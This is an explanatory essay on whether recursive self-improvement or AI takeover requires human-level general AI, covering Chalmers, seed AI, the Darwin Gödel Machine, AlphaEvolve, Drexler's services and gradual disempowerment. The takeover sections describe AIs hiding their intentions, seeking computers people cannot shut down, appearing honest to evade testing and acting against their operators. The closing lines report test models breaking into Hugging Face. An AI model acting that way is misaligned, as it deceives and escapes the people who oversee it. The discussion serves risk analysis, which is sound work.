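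Chalmers supports the first premise, which he calls the equivalence premise, mainly with the possibility of brain emulation. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. His other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster. He gives this argument a smaller role in his reply to critics, after Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence might evolve extremely rarely. Anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves must live somewhere it did, so our existence is weak evidence that it was easy.

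The extension premise, which takes the argument from AI to AI+, depends on people building AI by a method they can easily improve. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce a genius. Likewise, a more accurate emulation of an ordinary brain would still be an ordinary mind. Chalmers thinks programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are more promising, because people can usually improve a program or extend its training.

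The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts this in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), where he says that learning algorithms often reach a limit on a task, after which no amount of adjustment seems to help. He attributes recent gains largely to more data and larger neural networks. However, Chalmers counts extending the learning process as an improvement too, so these gains support his premise. Chalmers needs only enough improvement to get from human level to slightly above it.

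The amplification premise, which covers the step from AI+ to AI++, is Good's argument. Chalmers uses δ for the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and whoever built it. If each machine can build another that is at least δ more intelligent, enough generations will produce superintelligence.

The argument requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail. If the first machine were 10% more intelligent than its maker, the second 5% more intelligent than the first, the third 2.5% more intelligent than the second, and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

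Chalmers replies that small differences in design ability can matter enormously. Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This example shows that a better designer can achieve far more, but it doesn't show that the advantage keeps growing from one generation of machines to the next. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence and criticizes these growth assumptions instead.

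Human-level AI appears in the first premise, but Chalmers says the process could in principle start lower. A system far below human level might be able to build a significantly better one, which might do the same, and so on past human level. His theoretical example is the Gödel machine, a self-improving program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed. Nobody had built one when Chalmers wrote, and he saw large practical obstacles. He says humans are the clearest practical example of something that can amplify intelligence, and it isn't obvious that anything less intelligent could do it.

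### An ability that amplifies itself

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument for people who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. It replaces intelligence with two kinds of ability, G and H. G is an ability that helps a system create other systems with more of G, and programming might be an example. H is any other ability we care about that rises when G rises far enough, such as some kind of reasoning.

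Let G(x) be how much of the ability a system x has, and let G′(x) be the most that x could give to a system it creates. Chalmers calls G self-amplifying, starting from people, if two conditions hold:

- People can create a system with more G than they have, so G′(people) > G(people).
- In the series of systems that follows, a system with k times as much G as another can create systems with at least k times as much G as the other can.

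Suppose the human level of G is 1 and people create a machine with G = δ, where δ is greater than 1. That machine has δ times as much G as people do, so it can create one with at least δ × δ = δ². The next can reach δ³, and after n generations G is at least δⁿ. G grows a hundredfold in 49 generations if each machine is 10% better than its maker, and in 12 if each is 50% better.

H then rises too, as long as a large enough increase in G always brings H to any given level. But machines might become extraordinary programmers without getting better at science, war or making peace. Chalmers notes, though, that the machines don't need to have H themselves if they can build other systems that have it. For example, being a good designer probably doesn't make a machine happy, but it might help the machine create happy systems.

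In this version, the first machine has to surpass people in G, but its other abilities can start below human level and need never reach it. Emotional intelligence, which Kurzweil insists on, would be one of these other abilities unless designing AI requires it.

The human level still has some relevance because people start the series. They have to create something better than themselves at the one ability that matters.

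It's less clear whether any single ability can serve as G. Designing AI requires writing code, but also choosing which experiments to run, judging the results and noticing when an approach is hopeless. If those tasks draw on most of what people know about the world, a machine that surpassed people in G would have to be fairly general. Chalmers allows that the best path to intelligence may be through general intelligence.

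### Is the human level special?

Walsh sees no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point, though he accepts that some level of intelligence might be. He expects machines to become more intelligent than people, but doubts that their intelligence will run away. He says human intelligence lies on a wide spectrum that also includes cockroaches and mice. People vary as well, so it isn't clear whether a machine would have to pass the average person or the cleverest person who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin showed that humans are less special than they thought, and Walsh expects AI to show the same about human intelligence.

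Some arguments that human-level intelligence is a special threshold are unconvincing. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, says that some experts link human-level intelligence with universal computation by appealing to the Church–Turing thesis. On this thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly the same functions as a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. But an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could also compute those functions, and it still couldn't design a better AI just because of that.

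In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) instead cite the physicist Max Tegmark's three stages of life. Bacteria evolve both their bodies and their behaviour. Humans can redesign their behaviour by learning, but their bodies still evolve. An artificial general intelligence could redesign both its software and its hardware. This is a good reason to think AI could change faster than people, but it doesn't show that AI must reach human level before runaway progress can begin. A much less intelligent program can also have code and hardware that are easy to change.

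Walsh considers a better reply, which is that humans are the only creatures on Earth intelligent enough to design new intelligence. He says this assumes what it is supposed to prove, because people may not be intelligent enough to build a machine that starts a singularity. This is a good objection to anyone who claims a singularity will happen.

According to this argument, a machine must match its makers at designing AI before a singularity can happen. Suppose people have built the best AI they can, and it is worse than they are at designing AI. Suppose also that a worse designer can't create anything that a better designer couldn't. Then the AI can't design anything better than itself, because its makers couldn't either. It has to at least match them before it can improve on their work. The argument leaves open whether people will ever build such a machine.

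Under this argument, humans also have no special place on Walsh's spectrum. Human ability is the threshold only because humans currently design AI. If chimpanzees designed it, an AI would have to match chimpanzees.

But both suppositions can be challenged. People have limited time and staff, so they may not have built the best AI they can. A machine slightly worse than people at design, running day and night in thousands of copies, might find improvements that people could have found but hadn't. It might also be better than people at one part of design, such as testing huge numbers of possibilities.

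AI has already helped with parts of the work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, mentions systems that found better ways to train neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in running them. He uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include cases where people still do almost everything. These examples show that AI can contribute to the loop before it matches its makers, but not that it can keep the loop going without them.

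Yampolskiy is also unsure where the threshold lies. He thinks one can argue that self-improvement requires roughly human intelligence, but he doesn't rule out that a less intelligent system could do it. He suggests that human level might even be too low, since human programmers have access to their own "source code", DNA, and still can't work out how it produces their intelligence. But an AI would have an easier starting point than humans, who have no instructions for making a brain, because its makers could teach it the methods they used, as Good proposed in 1962.

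Walsh thinks one of the strongest arguments against the singularity is that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. By 2016, deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but those systems hadn't improved deep learning itself, which people had done with difficulty. People also find it easier to learn a particular skill than to get better at learning in general.

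This objection counts against the idea that any sufficiently intelligent machine will improve itself, but it fits well with Chalmers's second version, which requires one particular ability. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Yudkowsky made a similar distinction when he defined recursive self-improvement as increasing a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. The paper looks for the threshold in a system's capacity for self-reference, a more specific requirement than matching humans.

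Some writers make human-level AI part of the definition of an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe it as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. A weaker AI could never start an explosion in that sense, but only because the definition excludes it.

Walsh asks which humans a machine has to match. If the threshold is the ability to design AI, they are the people who build it. Chalmers's standard of an average person is then too low, and Good's standard of a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything is much higher than necessary. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggests that a critical milestone may come when AI can do the work of today's AI researchers, because it could then improve the development of its own successor. Researchers work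 in teams, so an AI that matched one of them might not match the group that built it, but people could run many copies of it.

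## The view that AI can set off runaway progress without being general

If an intelligence explosion requires only skill at designing AI, a machine could start one while remaining far behind people at most other things. Some writers think it could even start with a machine that is worse than its makers at designing AI, as long as the machine can keep improving.

*Singularity may not require AGI* (Tan, 2020) defines the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself faster than humans can improve it. This definition compares AI with humans only at improving AI, so a system could meet it without being general.

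The bolder position, which Eliot attributes to others, is that an AI below human level starts the explosion and soon passes that level. AI would then reach human level during the explosion and would not need to reach it beforehand. Eliot says nobody knows the minimum intelligence an explosion would need, and his own discussion concentrates on AI that has already reached human level.

Yudkowsky and the engineer Eric Drexler have each described how such a process might work. Yudkowsky imagines a single program that improves itself, while Drexler imagines many separate systems that improve one another.

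### Seed AI

Yudkowsky calls a machine that could start small and improve itself a "seed AI". Its makers build a program that can understand and rewrite its own code, and they leave most of its development to the program itself. Its other abilities, such as science or conversation, can be poor or missing at the start, because later versions can improve or add them.

A seed AI doesn't have to be a better designer than its makers at first, as long as it can find improvements they have missed. Each gain in programming skill then helps it find the next improvement. Chalmers's self-amplifying ability grows in much the same way, but in his version people must first build a machine with more of the ability than they have.

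Whether the growth continues depends on how many further improvements each improvement leads to. Suppose programmers give the machine its first 100 improvements. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9 more of the same size, the total approaches 1,000 and the process dies out. If each leads to an average of 1.1 more, the process keeps growing until something else limits it. The two cases would look much alike at the beginning, so early progress by a self-improving program doesn't show that an explosion will follow.

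*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that resembles a seed AI on a small scale. The program rewrites its own code to become a better programmer. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which would change its code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a change and then tests whether it helped.

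It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent studies the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature for itself and writes the feature into a copy of its code.
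3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Mediocre agents stay in the archive because they sometimes lead to better ones. The lineage of the best agent on one benchmark included two drops in score.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. In SWE-bench, an agent must fix problems in existing software, and in Polyglot, it must solve programming exercises in several languages.

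| Tasks solved | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks from the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The changes were practical. Agents gave themselves tools for viewing selected lines of a file and replacing short pieces of text, whereas the first agent had to view or replace a whole file. They also learned to attempt a task several times and have a language model pick the best attempt. These features still helped when the researchers swapped in other models, as the last two rows show.

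Almost a third of the apparent gain on Polyglot disappeared on the full benchmark, probably because the search had selected agents that happened to suit the 50 tasks it used. The main SWE-bench result may be slightly inflated for the same reason. The first agent was also deliberately simple, which left plenty of easy improvements to find.

A comparison run gives better evidence about self-improvement. In this run, the first agent made all the modifications, so improved agents never worked on their successors. Scores rose early on but soon levelled off. The full system kept improving for longer, which suggests that its agents became better not only at solving test problems but also at making improvements, as a seed AI would need to. However, the scores don't show progress speeding up from one round to the next.

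The language model stayed fixed throughout, so the system improved the tools around its intelligence but not the intelligence itself. The rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents were also fixed, and the researchers set the goal by choosing the benchmarks. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the best agent still fell short of the leading closed-source agents of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting a future version rewrite the scripts that train its model, but they left this out because training is expensive and complicated.

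Other systems relax some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This matters because the agent with the best test score won't necessarily produce the best successors, although Zhang and colleagues assumed that the two abilities are correlated.

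### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that an intelligence explosion doesn't need a machine that rewrites itself. In his account, AI development already consists of separate tasks, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these tasks requires an ability to do everything, so different AI services, meaning systems that each perform some task for a person or another program, could take them over one by one.

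His argument has three steps:

1. Advances in AI will let machines gradually take over and speed up all human tasks.
2. The parts of AI research that machines don't yet do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore let machines gradually take over and speed up all of AI research.

In this account, the feedback loop spans the whole field. A better training method might improve the service that searches for network designs, and a better design might improve the service that writes code. No service has to modify itself, because developers can replace it with a new version.

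Drexler calls the end result comprehensive AI services, a collection of services that can perform any task, if necessary by developing a new service for it. He expects the collection to become superintelligent, but he doesn't think a single general agent has to drive the process.

He thinks this route to an explosion is shorter than building a self-improving agent. Such an agent would need the same research abilities as the services, and its makers would also have to combine them in one independent, tightly integrated system.

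He also argues that progress could speed up a great deal before anyone had built a general agent. In the usual story, a self-improving agent becomes good at developing AI first and at everything else later. But people who could build something that good at developing AI could apply the same technology to ordinary research.

The argument depends mostly on the first of its three steps, which anyone who thinks some research will always need people will reject. In 2019 Drexler could cite programs that had discovered better network designs and training algorithms, but people still had to define the range of possibilities for them to search. He expected fundamental new ideas to depend on human insight for some time, but thought that automating routine work could greatly speed up testing and combining them.

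### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs by trial and selection, is a good example of such a service (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the results. AlphaEvolve gives earlier attempts and their scores to Google's Gemini language models, which propose changes to the code. It then runs and scores each new program and stores it as material for later attempts.

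Google used AlphaEvolve on several parts of the computing systems that train and run its AI:

- **Data centres.** AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, so that less capacity sits idle when a machine runs out of memory but still has processing power to spare. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.
- **Training.** It found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made that routine 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
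- **Chips.** It removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips. Other design software also caught this improvement later in the process.
- **Running models.** It sped up a central routine in one widely used type of model by 32%.

The training result comes closest to self-improvement. In its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind says the system made training more efficient for the Gemini models it runs on. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve performs better with better language models. Both halves of a feedback loop are therefore present, since the system helps to train Gemini and a better Gemini would improve the system.

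The loop was weak, though. Speeding up the routine by 23% cut training time by only 1%, so the routine must have taken up about a twentieth of the total. Even if AlphaEvolve had made it instantaneous, training time would have fallen by only about 5%. If every round of improvement cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds, or about 17 years at three months a round. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each round takes months.

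The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Novikov and colleagues say that the time needed to optimise this kind of routine fell from several months of work (weeks, according to the announcement) to days of automated experiments. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company regularly used the system to design its next AI chips. It also reported that the system had taken two days to find better rules for managing cache, a computer's fast temporary storage, where earlier work had taken people months.

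People chose the goals in all of these projects. For the training routine, engineers decided to reduce running time without changing the underlying mathematics. AlphaEvolve couldn't decide that the routine was unimportant and work on something else. It also depends on automatic scoring, which rules out many research problems where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

### Is a full set of services general AI under another name?

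Somebody has to notice that a routine is worth optimising, decide whether a benchmark measures anything useful, and abandon a project that isn't making progress. These decisions require knowledge of mathematics, engineering and costs, and some sense of what people want. An obvious objection to Drexler is that services able to do all of this would be general AI under another name.

Experience with AlphaEvolve supports the idea that research needs this kind of judgement. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users spent many months working out the hidden constraints in their problems and the scoring schemes that would guide the system to valid solutions. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made its first mathematical discoveries, and advised the team on how to state them.

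Breadth also seems to help with the technical work. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used small language models trained only on code and could develop programs of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve uses leading general-purpose models, which can draw on written explanations and research papers, and it can develop programs hundreds of lines long. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. But AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both rely on broadly trained models, so neither shows that narrow AI could do the same work alone.

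Drexler accepts much of the objection. He defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and he says that a service for developing new services meets this definition. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), the slides for a talk, he writes that the "C" in the name, for "comprehensive", fills the same role as the "G" in AGI. But he denies that any one system in the collection has to be general, just as a university can cover physics, law and medicine without employing anyone who knows all three.

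The services would need something to coordinate them, just as a university needs people to run it. Drexler treats coordination as another service. He also argues that a system can have very broad knowledge and still do only one job. For example, an excellent translation system might draw on psychology, history and chemistry, but it only turns one text into another. A service that chose research projects might likewise know a great deal and only rank proposals. However, ranking them well would probably take much of the judgement that the objection is about, so the service might need broad understanding even though its task was narrow.

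Language models have made the services in Drexler's account look less separate, since the same model can translate, write code and suggest experiments. Four years after his original account, Drexler said in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, even though language models were far from anything he had expected.

Part of this disagreement is about what "general AI" means. Drexler's completed set of services is general AI if the term can cover a collection of systems, but if it has to mean a single agent, the explosion he describes can happen without it. Services that covered only AI research could fall well short of Kurzweil's broader standard.

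Whether progress can run away while the collection still has gaps is an empirical question. People would have to fill those gaps, and Kurzweil's point about human bottlenecks suggests that they would slow everything else down. Drexler thinks they needn't. He expects basic research to need little human supervision because it doesn't act directly on the world, and he expects people to move from technical work to describing tasks and judging results. But AlphaEvolve's expert users took many months to describe the task and decide how to judge the results.

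## The view that AI weaker than humans could take over

A takeover doesn't require an intelligence explosion, because AI systems might gain lasting control without designing a better AI. Several writers think machines no more intelligent than people, or much less intelligent, could do this, although few of them call it a singularity. Their arguments involve three kinds of AI: systems slightly weaker than people but very numerous, systems strong at only a few things, and systems that are poor overall but trusted with important decisions.

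### Slightly weaker, but very numerous

In his 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky asks what would happen if AIs with roughly human abilities worked together against humanity. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He leaves the AIs' motives for later posts and argues only about whether they could succeed. Karnofsky never mentions a singularity in the post, and his main argument does not rely on superintelligence.

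The argument starts with the number of copies. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI already has enough computing power to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which forecasts AI partly by comparing it with biological brains. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP (single steps of arithmetic) and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run:

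10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is roughly 317 million years of work. The computing used to train the AI could therefore run about 317 million copies for a year, a number equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies that could run at once depends on how quickly the developers did the training. If training took a year, the computers used for it could run 317 million copies at a time. Training in three months would require computers four times as powerful, which could run nearly 1.3 billion.

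Both of Karnofsky's inputs are uncertain. His running cost is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and his training figure is about ten times her central estimate of the computing available in 2036. Changing them gives smaller populations:

| Assumption | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's figures | 317 million |
| Running a copy takes ten times as much computing | 32 million |
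| Training takes a tenth as much computing | 32 million |
| Both changes | 3.2 million |

Karnofsky says that using all of Cotra's central assumptions together would give more copies than his own figures. Even the lowest figure in the table is larger than the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The number of copies could then grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

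Karnofsky imagines AIs that can do more or less anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. His argument still has some force if the AIs are a little less capable. If each copy did a tenth as much useful work as a person, 317 million copies would do the work of about 32 million people. A weaker AI might also be cheaper to run, which would allow more copies.

But a takeover also requires secrecy, and having many copies makes secrecy harder. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance each year of accidentally revealing the plan, 317 million copies would reveal it about 317 times a year. An AI slightly worse than people at everything would be slightly worse at hiding its intentions.

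Karnofsky expects scattered incidents in which AIs cause trouble, but he doesn't expect these to stop the world from using AI. Most of the AIs would behave well until they saw a real chance of winning, as people often do before a revolution. In the meantime, companies and governments would put them to work throughout the economy, perhaps in robots and weapons too. The AIs would then need some computers that people couldn't shut down. They might get these through human allies or by hiding their activity on a company's machines.

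Karnofsky thinks AIs belonging to rival companies and governments won't keep one another in check if they coordinate instead of serving their owners. Such coordination is a big assumption. Copies of one model might well share goals, but it is less obvious why models from competing developers would.

### Strong at the few things that matter

According to a common argument, AI could become superintelligent, and a superintelligence could take over the world. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), the researcher Kaj Sotala points out that superintelligence matters to this argument only because it includes the abilities a takeover needs, so an AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, even if it were "dumb" in other ways.

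Sotala calls these abilities crucial capabilities and concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How good an AI would have to be at them depends on the world's defences. In some situations no special ability is necessary, since a person with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. The criticism that intelligence has many dimensions doesn't undermine this view, because an AI needs to be strong only in the dimensions that matter for the attack.

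The "dumb" AI in this piece is still a general AI. Sotala goes further in the abstract of the longer work, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, saying that crucial capabilities could appear anywhere between near-term narrow AI and full superintelligence.

Bostrom calls an advantage large enough to bring complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Sotala adds a lower level, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a global catastrophe with at least ten million deaths. A narrow AI could plausibly reach the lower level first. An AI that was excellent at attacking computers might do enormous damage but still be unable to run a power grid, settle disputes among its human helpers or deal with an unexpected shortage. To stay in control, it would need other systems or people to do those things.

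Sotala also explains why a weak AI might attack even when it would probably fail. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success now. Waiting would raise this to 40%, but there is an 80% chance that a rival AI will act first and ruin its plans. Its chance of success if it waits is then 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, so it does better by acting immediately. In one of Sotala's scenarios, "the wars of the desperate AIs", several systems reason this way and cause catastrophic damage before people contain them. None of them takes over, but Sotala thinks the turmoil could make a later AI harder to control.

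An AI also needs some freedom to act, which people might give it voluntarily. Sotala lists reasons they might do this, including competition between companies, moral beliefs about AI, and confidence that a system is safe. Someone close to death might also release an AI out of desperation. An AI could be in control even if its makers officially limited it to giving advice. If its advice to a company had never been wrong, employees might not want to risk their jobs by going against it.

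### Poor systems with authority

In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks worrying about the singularity distracts people from a nearer danger that has already begun: "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence." He describes the singularity as an idea with just enough scientific plausibility to spread and a thrilling ending about robot rulers.

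Each step towards such a takeover is reasonable at the time. A calculator is faster and more reliable than arithmetic on paper, and satellite navigation tracks location better than most people do. If a diagnostic program proves more accurate than any doctor, hospitals ought to use it, and a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. The doctor still formally makes the final decision but has little freedom to disagree with the program.

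Dennett sees nothing wrong with this if people remember what the machines can't do and keep their own skills, but he doubts that they will. People readily credit machines with understanding, as they did with ELIZA in its early days, so they will be tempted to use a system for jobs it wasn't designed to do. They also lose skills they don't practise. He thought people had become so dependent on the internet that, although it has no plans of its own, a crash could cause enough panic to destroy society within days.

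The computer scientist Pedro Domingos makes a similar point. In an interview by Kwang (2018) for Channel NewsAsia, he said that computers have already taken over and that the real trouble is that they are too stupid, although people worry about them becoming too smart. He doesn't mean that people have lost control for good. Financial Sense's *One Algorithm to Rule Them All* reports that he sees AI as an extension of human intelligence and asks why anyone would build AI with goals separate from ours. He would like computers to be more intelligent because they already make many decisions for people. Dennett's warning about lost skills would still apply to more intelligent computers, perhaps more strongly, because people would have more reason to rely on them.

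The software consultant and novelist Daniel Suarez imagined how a simple program might gain real power. In his novel, according to P2P Foundation's *Daemon*, a game designer builds a relatively simple AI that waits for news of his death and then starts a worldwide revolution. It assigns tasks to human followers and coordinates them over a network, and the followers supply much of the flexibility that the program lacks. But an interviewer told Suarez that the AI systems in his books seemed implausibly accurate and far beyond the software of the day.

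In *Daemon: Bot-mediated Reality*, a talk at the Long Now Foundation, Suarez (2008) argued that real "bots", programs that act on their own across the internet, had already begun to take over. His evidence was that they calculated credit scores, collected road tolls and watched city streets. He accepted that they were narrow AI at best, but compared them to parasites, which can be dangerous without being clever. Stray, who heard the talk, writes in *Weak AI Will Win* that on this view people could lose control well before anything on the internet became conscious.

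Suarez described two bad outcomes. In the first, automation lets a few people run society while everyone else loses any say in important decisions. This would be a takeover by people who own machines. In the second, nobody controls the bots, for instance because the only person who knew a password has died. This comes closer to a takeover by AI, but a lost password matters only if people can't unplug the program, either because they depend on it or because it can spread.

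### Losing control without a seizure of power

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways people could lose control of the future as they give machines more work. He doesn't mention a singularity, and he thinks the familiar story of one malicious AI suddenly overpowering everyone is probably wrong.

His first scenario comes from the difference between what people want and what they can measure. Machine learning improves a system by trial and error against some measure of success, so it is better at reducing the number of reported crimes than at preventing crime, and better at persuading people than at helping them find out what is true.

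Suppose a city judges its automated police by the number of complaints and how safe residents say they feel. Preventing crime would improve both measures, but so would discouraging complaints and hiding failures. The measures remain a fair guide while the systems optimise them only weakly, but as the systems try more strategies, they become more likely to find ones that improve the measures without making anyone safer.

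People will notice some of these problems and choose better measures, and Christiano expects this to work for a while. Eventually, however, society becomes too complicated for people to work out repairs by reasoning, so they look for those by trial and error too, using another imperfect measure. People may be getting richer, and experts may disagree about whether anything is wrong. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. There may be no single moment when everyone realises that human intentions no longer decide what happens.

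In the second scenario, some of the systems try to gain influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and an AI that seeks influence has a good reason to perform well, because people give more responsibility to useful systems. Testing whether systems seem honest doesn't solve the problem, because such an AI will also try to seem honest. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce these systems. He is somewhat reassured that training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to scheme.

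If such systems spread, they behave well while people can still replace them. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes several automated systems to fail, those failures disrupt other systems, and people can't restore order without the machines. People could also lose control quietly. Military leaders might give an order, find that their automated forces ignore it, and discover that any response depends on the same machines.

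How far this supports the claim about weak AI is debatable. The LessWrong comment *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"* objects to reading even the first scenario as a story about narrow tools. In the second scenario, the systems understand the world in detail and can eventually outthink whatever is supposed to catch them. They could still be worse than people at many things, but not at everything. The first scenario could also happen with less capable AI, because even a simple program can pursue a bad measure, but people could more easily see what such a program was doing and correct it.

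### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI seeks power. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because these systems need people to function. If machines take over the work, people lose this source of influence, and their votes and spending choices may not be enough to replace it.

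Kulveit and colleagues begin with the economy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers as pay. Companies make what people want because people spend their wages. If AI does the work, people lose wages and companies have less reason to serve them. Companies that keep humans in charge of decisions may lose to faster rivals that don't, and people may stop learning skills they expect machines to replace. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not mean that workers were safe.

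The argument about culture is that AI could help harmful ideas survive. Such ideas have always needed human followers, and an idea that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AIs can create, choose and pass on ideas, that limit no longer applies. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its conversations, news outlets reported them, and the material entered the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the personality spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

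Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. This gives citizens some power even in dictatorships, because soldiers can refuse orders. States funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police and soldiers might depend on its citizens even less.

The three processes can also strengthen one another. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising that protect it. Even a sensible remedy, such as government support for people who have lost their jobs, can have this effect, because it makes them dependent on the state when the state needs them less. In a milder outcome, people remain wealthy but no longer decide much. In the worst outcome, machines outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs.

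Kulveit and colleagues assume that machines become better competitors than people in almost every social role, so their full argument doesn't cover AI that stays below human level. But AI doesn't have to do better work than people to compete with them if it is much cheaper. They note that people already use AI to produce stories and pictures that fall short of the best human work, because it costs little and can suit each user's taste. Weak AI could therefore start the process. Wherever machines remained inadequate, though, employers and governments would still need people, who would keep some bargaining power.

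*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed reply, disputes each part of the argument:

- **Economy.** People can own the companies and machines even if they no longer earn wages. Income from AI would then go to its human owners, and governments could tax any income that AIs kept for themselves.
- **Culture.** AIs may produce most films, books and arguments, but people with money would still choose what to buy. Others would see that people who fell for harmful ideas were doing badly, and would copy those who were doing well.
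- **Government.** Ordinary citizens might lose influence, but it is hard to see how political leaders and the heads of AI companies would lose theirs if their AIs did what they wanted.

The reply concludes that a few people would probably gain extreme power, unless the AIs are misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what people want. It estimates that well-aligned AI leaving everyone powerless is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad if the AI made better decisions and made them for people's benefit.

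Much of the disagreement is about competition. A company that tells its AI to make the company as powerful as possible has an advantage over one that adds the condition that people must stay in charge, because the condition limits what the second company can do. But the first company's owners have little reason to give an order that would end their own control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that only a few dozen people run the leading companies and countries, so they could probably reach an agreement, especially with truthful superintelligent AIs to warn them.

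That last point doesn't help if AI is still weaker than people. Leaders' AI advisers would then be mediocre and might not notice a slow loss of control or know how to stop it. But leaders would also still need large numbers of people, so the loss of control would be less advanced.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects instead that these accounts leave out resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he says that in such scenarios each harm makes the next one worse, while strikes, political movements and changes of opinion hardly slow anything down. He thinks the history of technology gives good reason to expect conflict. His "social singularity" is a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect advanced AI, so it could happen before such AI exists.

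Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but think that countries or companies that hold back will lose out to those that don't. This is a reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but it doesn't show that resistance will fail. A prolonged conflict over AI would also look very different from the smooth decline they describe.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

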